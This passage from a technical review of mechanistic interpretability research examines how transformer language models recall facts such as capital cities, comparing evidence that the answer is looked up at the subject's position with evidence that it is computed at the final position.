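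These numbers only partly fit the suggestion. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of copying for a person's nationality or a country's language, and a subject vector probably contains such facts. But capitals are their main example of copying, and in OLMo 3 7B capitals are among the easiest attributes to read from the subject.

GPT-2 Medium is far smaller than OLMo 3 7B, so it may not retrieve "Warsaw" at "Poland" at all. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the subject also came before the answer in larger models, up to BLOOM, and this pattern looked clearer in models with more layers. Merullo and colleagues decoded only the final position, so their data do not show whether the vector at "Poland" already contained the capital.

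### Heads that carry both the country and the capital

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) examines how a country's name reaches the final position in prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The experiments are mainly on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and use 225 prompts (15 wordings for each of 15 countries). Under the vocabulary projection, the country becomes visible at the final position in layer 9, and the capital overtakes it in layer 10.

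To find the heads responsible, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average over all the test prompts, which removes information about the particular country. They measured only the direct effect on the output, excluding effects through later layers. Head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) contributed most to the correct capital. Both attend mainly to the country. The more strongly they attend to it, the more their output favours the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0.

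L9H8 does more than copy. When the researchers multiplied the country's vector by the head's OV matrix and projected the result, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when the researchers used the country's plain embedding, which no MLP has processed. L10H0 did not produce capitals in this way. It is active in many tasks, whereas L9H8 responds mainly to prompts about countries.

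The MLP in layer 10 acts next. The country is more probable than the capital just before this MLP and less probable just after it. Yet the MLP's output, projected on its own, gives both words a probability of about zero. Lv and colleagues therefore approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of the vectors it receives plus a constant vector $b$. Replacing the MLPs with these approximations changed the capital's average score very little (13.08 against 13.15).

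They then looked only at the plane that contains the output weights of the country and of its capital. In that plane, the constant for layer 10 points from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. The MLP's whole output is much less aligned with that direction (0.361). Because the test leaves out everything outside the plane, it shows which way the constant pushes the output but not how strongly. Since the answer to every prompt is a capital, the regression cannot separate a "capital of" vector from a constant that the MLP would add whatever the prompt.

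GPT-2 small therefore mixes lookup at the subject with lookup at the final position. The model copies the country's name and a later MLP pushes towards the answer, as in GPT-2 Medium. But L9H8 also writes some capitals to the final position, as in the three-step account. The head can produce these capitals from a plain embedding, so part of the lookup happens in its own parameters, between the two positions. The choice between Paris and Rome has to come from what the heads have written, from the MLP's variable part, or from the similarity between the output weights of "France" and "Paris", because the MLP's constant is the same for every country.

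The balance also depends on the relation and the wording. For products and their developers, such as the iPhone and Apple, L9H8 is inactive and the developer's name is already visible at layer 8, before L10H0 copies the product's name. The model therefore seems to reach at least part of the answer without L10H0.

When Lv and colleagues put the country first ("France's capital is"), the country's peak probability at layer 9 fell from about 50% to 5%, and "located" became the top token in almost every prompt. The same two heads still mattered, and adding one worked example to the prompt removed the difference. "Beats Music is owned by" also puts the subject first, so a weak trace of the subject at the final position does not show that the model skipped the copying step.

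Lv and colleagues report that the main steps also hold in GPT-2 Medium and Large, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B. They used only 15 countries and 14 products, most of them very well known.

### Recall in English followed by translation

A newer model uses a different mixture, looking up the attribute first and then transforming it at the final position. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 2,862 facts in six languages, with prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is".

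For English prompts, the relation rather than the subject often shows up at the final position in the middle layers. At layer 16, "religion" or an equivalent was the top token in 43.3% of cases. The answer became the top token increasingly often from layer 15, peaking at layer 21. This order matches the three-step account, although the top token at layer 16 was not a relation word for more than half of the prompts.

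For Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the English answer came first, around layer 21, and the Japanese word overtook it only in the last layers. Activation patching suggested that the MLPs in layers 22 to 27 do most of the conversion from English to Japanese. So these late MLPs turn a word already at the final position, such as "Buddhism", into a related one, as the MLP in GPT-2 Medium does with "Poland".

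Adding a fixed vector helps here too. Lu and colleagues averaged the final-position vectors over translation prompts, subtracted the average over recall prompts, and added the difference at layer 21. When the model had found the right English answer, it then produced the right word in the prompt's language 67.74% of the time, up from 39.56%. This suggests that later layers can use the English answer, but doesn't show that they rely on it without the added vector.

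### A subject vector that holds a stack of answers

The purest version of lookup at the subject is the idealized network in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, where the subject's vector holds the answer for each relation in a separate block.

Its Theorem 4.1 gives the size required. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, a one-layer transformer can recall all $NR$ facts with vectors of length

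$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

and an MLP whose width also grows only with $R \log N$. One attention head per relation can do the selecting instead of the MLP, with slightly longer vectors. The proof lets all relations share the same set of answers, which is the hard case for a fixed relation vector.

An example with two relations shows how the MLP selects an answer. Anna was born in Paris and died in Rome, and Ben was born in Rome and died in Paris. Let the code for Paris be (1, 1) and the code for Rome be (1, −1). The proof uses longer codes to keep thousands of answers distinct.

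| Vector | "Born in" block | "Died in" block | Relation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| "born in" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| "died in" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

For the prompt "Anna died in", attention adds the two vectors at the final position, which gives (1, 1, 1, −1, 2). The MLP then computes a penalty for each block. If $j$ is the relation number in the prompt and $\ell$ is the block's number, the penalty is $p = 2|j - \ell|$. Each number $z$ in the block becomes

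$$\max(0,\, z - p) - \max(0,\, -z - p)$$

Here $j$ is 2. The "born in" block has a penalty of 2, so each 1 becomes max(0, −1) − max(0, −3), which is zero. The "died in" block has no penalty, so its numbers, 1 and −1, pass through unchanged and give the code for Rome. With Ben's vector, the same MLP outputs (1, 1), the code for Paris. Nothing in the MLP is specific to Anna, Ben or either city.

In the version without an MLP, a head whose relation is not in the prompt attends to the relation token. The blocks at that token are all zero, so the head adds nothing.

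### Freezing the selector and changing the facts

The proof shows only that such a network can exist, so the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether they learn the same structure. For each relation, a linear map could recover the attribute from the trained subject vector almost perfectly, provided the vectors had enough dimensions.

The researchers needed these maps to test a frozen MLP on new random facts. They used the maps to calculate the vector each subject would need to encode its new answers. The frozen MLP then reached substantial accuracy, whereas a network that stored the old facts in its MLP would have scored at chance. Networks trained with fixed random subject vectors did score near chance, which shows that the test can fail.

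A related experiment changed only one attribute in a subject's vector. The network's answers to questions about that attribute changed to match, and its answers about other relations stayed mostly the same.

These are one-layer models with a vocabulary of subjects, relations and answers. Their attention was fixed to weight the tokens equally, so only the MLP could do the selecting.

### One key for each subject and relation

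In the opposite design, the subject's vector only identifies the subject, and an MLP at the final position stores the facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) analysed a one-layer transformer of this kind in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. Its attention layer picks out the subject and the relation and adds their vectors, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer.

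Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, give a version simple enough to follow neuron by neuron. The vectors for subjects, relations and answers all have length one and are at right angles to each other. For each pair of a subject and an answer, one neuron has as its key the subject's vector plus the vectors of all relations that link the two, and as its value the answer's vector. The neuron squares the match between its key and the input. (Two further neurons per pair recover a missing relation or a missing subject.)

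For "Anna died in", the input is the vector for Anna plus the vector for "died in":

| Key | Value | Match | Match squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna + born in | Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Anna + died in | Rome | 2 | 4 |
| Ben + born in | Rome | 0 | 0 |
| Ben + died in | Paris | 1 | 1 |

Rome correctly outscores Paris, 4 to 2. Paris gets its points from two half-matches, one with the right person and the wrong relation, and one with the right relation and the wrong person. The full match wins because the matches are squared. Without squaring, both cities would score 2.

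Like the selecting MLP, this MLP depends on both the subject and the relation, but it also contains the facts, so new facts about Anna would require new weights. It also differs from the MLP that Merullo and colleagues describe, which adds nearly the same vector for every subject and so cannot hold a separate entry for each subject and relation.

Nichani and colleagues also built a network with no MLP, in which the heads store the facts. One group of heads maps a subject to the sum of all its answers, and another maps a relation to the sum of all answers it allows. Only the right answer appears in both sums, so the network uses additive recall. The construction requires that no two relations share an answer, so it would not cover Anna and Ben.

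### What the two designs predict about size

Nichani and colleagues prove that a key-value MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to the number of subject-relation pairs, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no network with fixed embeddings can do much better. If each of 10 relations allows 8 answers, each fact takes 3 bits to specify, so 1,000 subjects need at least 30,000 bits in the weights. In their experiments, the number of facts a network could memorize grew in proportion to its number of parameters, and MLP parameters could partly replace attention parameters.

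The stack design needs far fewer MLP parameters. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives vectors of length 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. A key-value MLP would have to store 65,536 pairs, and twice as many if the number of subjects doubled. But the total parameter count is similar, because the facts still take up space in the table of subject vectors, which gains a row for every new subject.

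The experiments in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* match both predictions. The researchers fixed the number of relations at eight, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the shortest vectors that gave 95% accuracy. With trainable subject vectors, the required length grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With fixed random vectors and an MLP of constant width, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects. When the MLP widened along with the vectors, the required length grew with the square root of the number of subjects. One would expect this if the parameter count has to match the number of facts, because the parameter count then grows with the square of the vector length.

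### What the two designs predict about errors

If the vectors have too few dimensions to hold the stack, its blocks have to share dimensions and the selector returns a mixture. The network should then often answer with another attribute of the right subject, such as Anna's birthplace when asked where she died.

The researchers tested this with 4,096 subjects, 16 relations and vectors of length 48. The network got 59% of facts right. In 84% of its errors, it gave another of the same subject's attributes, compared with 0.37% for random wrong answers. The right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. A network with fixed random vectors and similar accuracy (55%) made this kind of error 39% of the time. Since that is also far above chance, the two designs differ only in how often they make this error.

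For key-value memories, the theory suggests other errors. A memory too small to hold all its facts does best by keeping the most frequent ones, so its errors should fall mainly on rare facts. Nichani and colleagues also show that, at one stage of training, a simplified network uses the relation but ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it would name a random country's capital. This result describes the order in which the network learns, and a fully trained network that is too small need not fail the same way.

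Nobody seems to have classified the errors of pretrained models this way. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* compares the errors it reports to a model confusing one capital city with another, but that mistake has the right relation and the wrong subject, so it fits the relation-only stage better. Answering "Sydney" for the capital of Australia would be closer to a failure to select the right block.

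### Probing pretrained models for the stack

The same researchers looked for stacked answers in five pretrained models: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. Their dataset covered 42 relations and 4,610 subjects, which were people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the subject's vector to the output weights of the answer's first token. They tested each probe on subjects left out of training, ranking the correct token against the whole vocabulary.

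For people, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so 1 is perfect) was 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer. At the best layer, it was 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. The best layer was usually in the upper half of the network.

The score at layer 0 is high because the relations for people include gender, country of birth and main language, which a probe can often guess from a name. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore better evidence of enrichment than the peak. To check that the results didn't depend on their own dataset, which they had compiled with Claude, the researchers repeated the test in three of the models on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that each model knew. The probes ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of these facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always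 giving the most common answer.

The evidence on pretrained models is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. The probes show that a linear map can find the answer in the subject's vector, but not that the model reads it from there. The swaps of single attributes and the frozen-MLP test do give evidence about what a model uses, but they were possible only in the small trained networks.

Rohweder and colleagues argue that the key-value and stack designs can both occur in a pretrained model. Early and middle layers could look up a subject's attributes and write them into its vector, and the relation could then determine which attribute is selected. Some such lookup seems necessary for "Beats Music", because a name of several tokens has no single embedding where training could store a stack. In Pythia 2.8B, the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 write an athlete's sport into the vector at the end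 of the athlete's name.

These early MLPs would be key-value stores whose keys are names. When the subject comes first in the prompt, the keys cannot be subject-relation pairs, because the relation has not appeared yet. A lookup keyed on such pairs can only happen at a position with access to both parts, which is the final position or, in prompts such as "The capital of France is", the subject itself.

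### Observations that bear on the two routes

| Observation | Expected if lookup is at the subject | Expected if lookup is at the final position | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the last subject position encodes | The attribute | The subject's identity is enough | Attributes of people readable with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 at the best layer, in five models (*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*); capital among the top five tokens for 42% of countries in OLMo 3 7B (Rohweder and colleagues) |
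| What the final position decodes mid-network | The relation, then the answer | The subject, then the answer | Subject, then capital, in GPT-2 Medium (Merullo and colleagues) and GPT-2 small (Lv and colleagues); relation word in 43.3% of English prompts, then the answer, in Llama 3.2 3B (Lu and colleagues) |
| Effect of removing late MLPs | Small, if heads write the answer | Large | BLOOM loses 73 points on a colour task when it has to recall the word's form and 17 when it can copy it (Merullo and colleagues) |
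| Whether an MLP's output works for another subject | No clear prediction | Yes, if the MLP adds a fixed vector | Right capital first in 21.3% of cases in GPT-2 Medium; weaker in GPT-J (Merullo and colleagues) |

The removal test distinguishes the two routes least well. A network that stores a set of answers at the subject may still need an MLP at the final position to select one, so heavy damage from removing that MLP is compatible with both routes. Late MLPs also have opposing effects. In GPT-2 small, the last layer lowers the probability of the right capital, and when Lv and colleagues cancelled that effect in both its attention and its MLP, the probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

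When one component is removed, others can also compensate. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with three right answers, where attention at the last token raises the scores of all three in the final layers. When the last token was blocked from attending to itself, the late MLPs raised those scores further, possibly to compensate. Attention heads could respond similarly when MLPs are removed.

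The results differ most clearly in what can be decoded from the final position, but they come from different models and prompts. Merullo and colleagues gave a worked example in the prompt, unlike Lu and colleagues. No published study seems to have applied both sets of tests to the same facts in the same model.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's study of two-step tasks is the closest work. Across the models they tested, tasks that were better fit by one fixed shift tended to show less trace of their intermediate answer, with an average $r^2$ of 0.66. They did not examine whether a one-step fact is ready at the subject or only after the subject is copied.

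A direct test would change only the part of the vector at "Poland" that encodes Warsaw, leave the part that identifies Poland, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Hernandez and colleagues made similar edits in GPT-J, and the answers changed. But they derived each edit from the whole path between the subject vector and the output, including the later MLPs, so an edit could have worked by changing the subject identity those MLPs receive.
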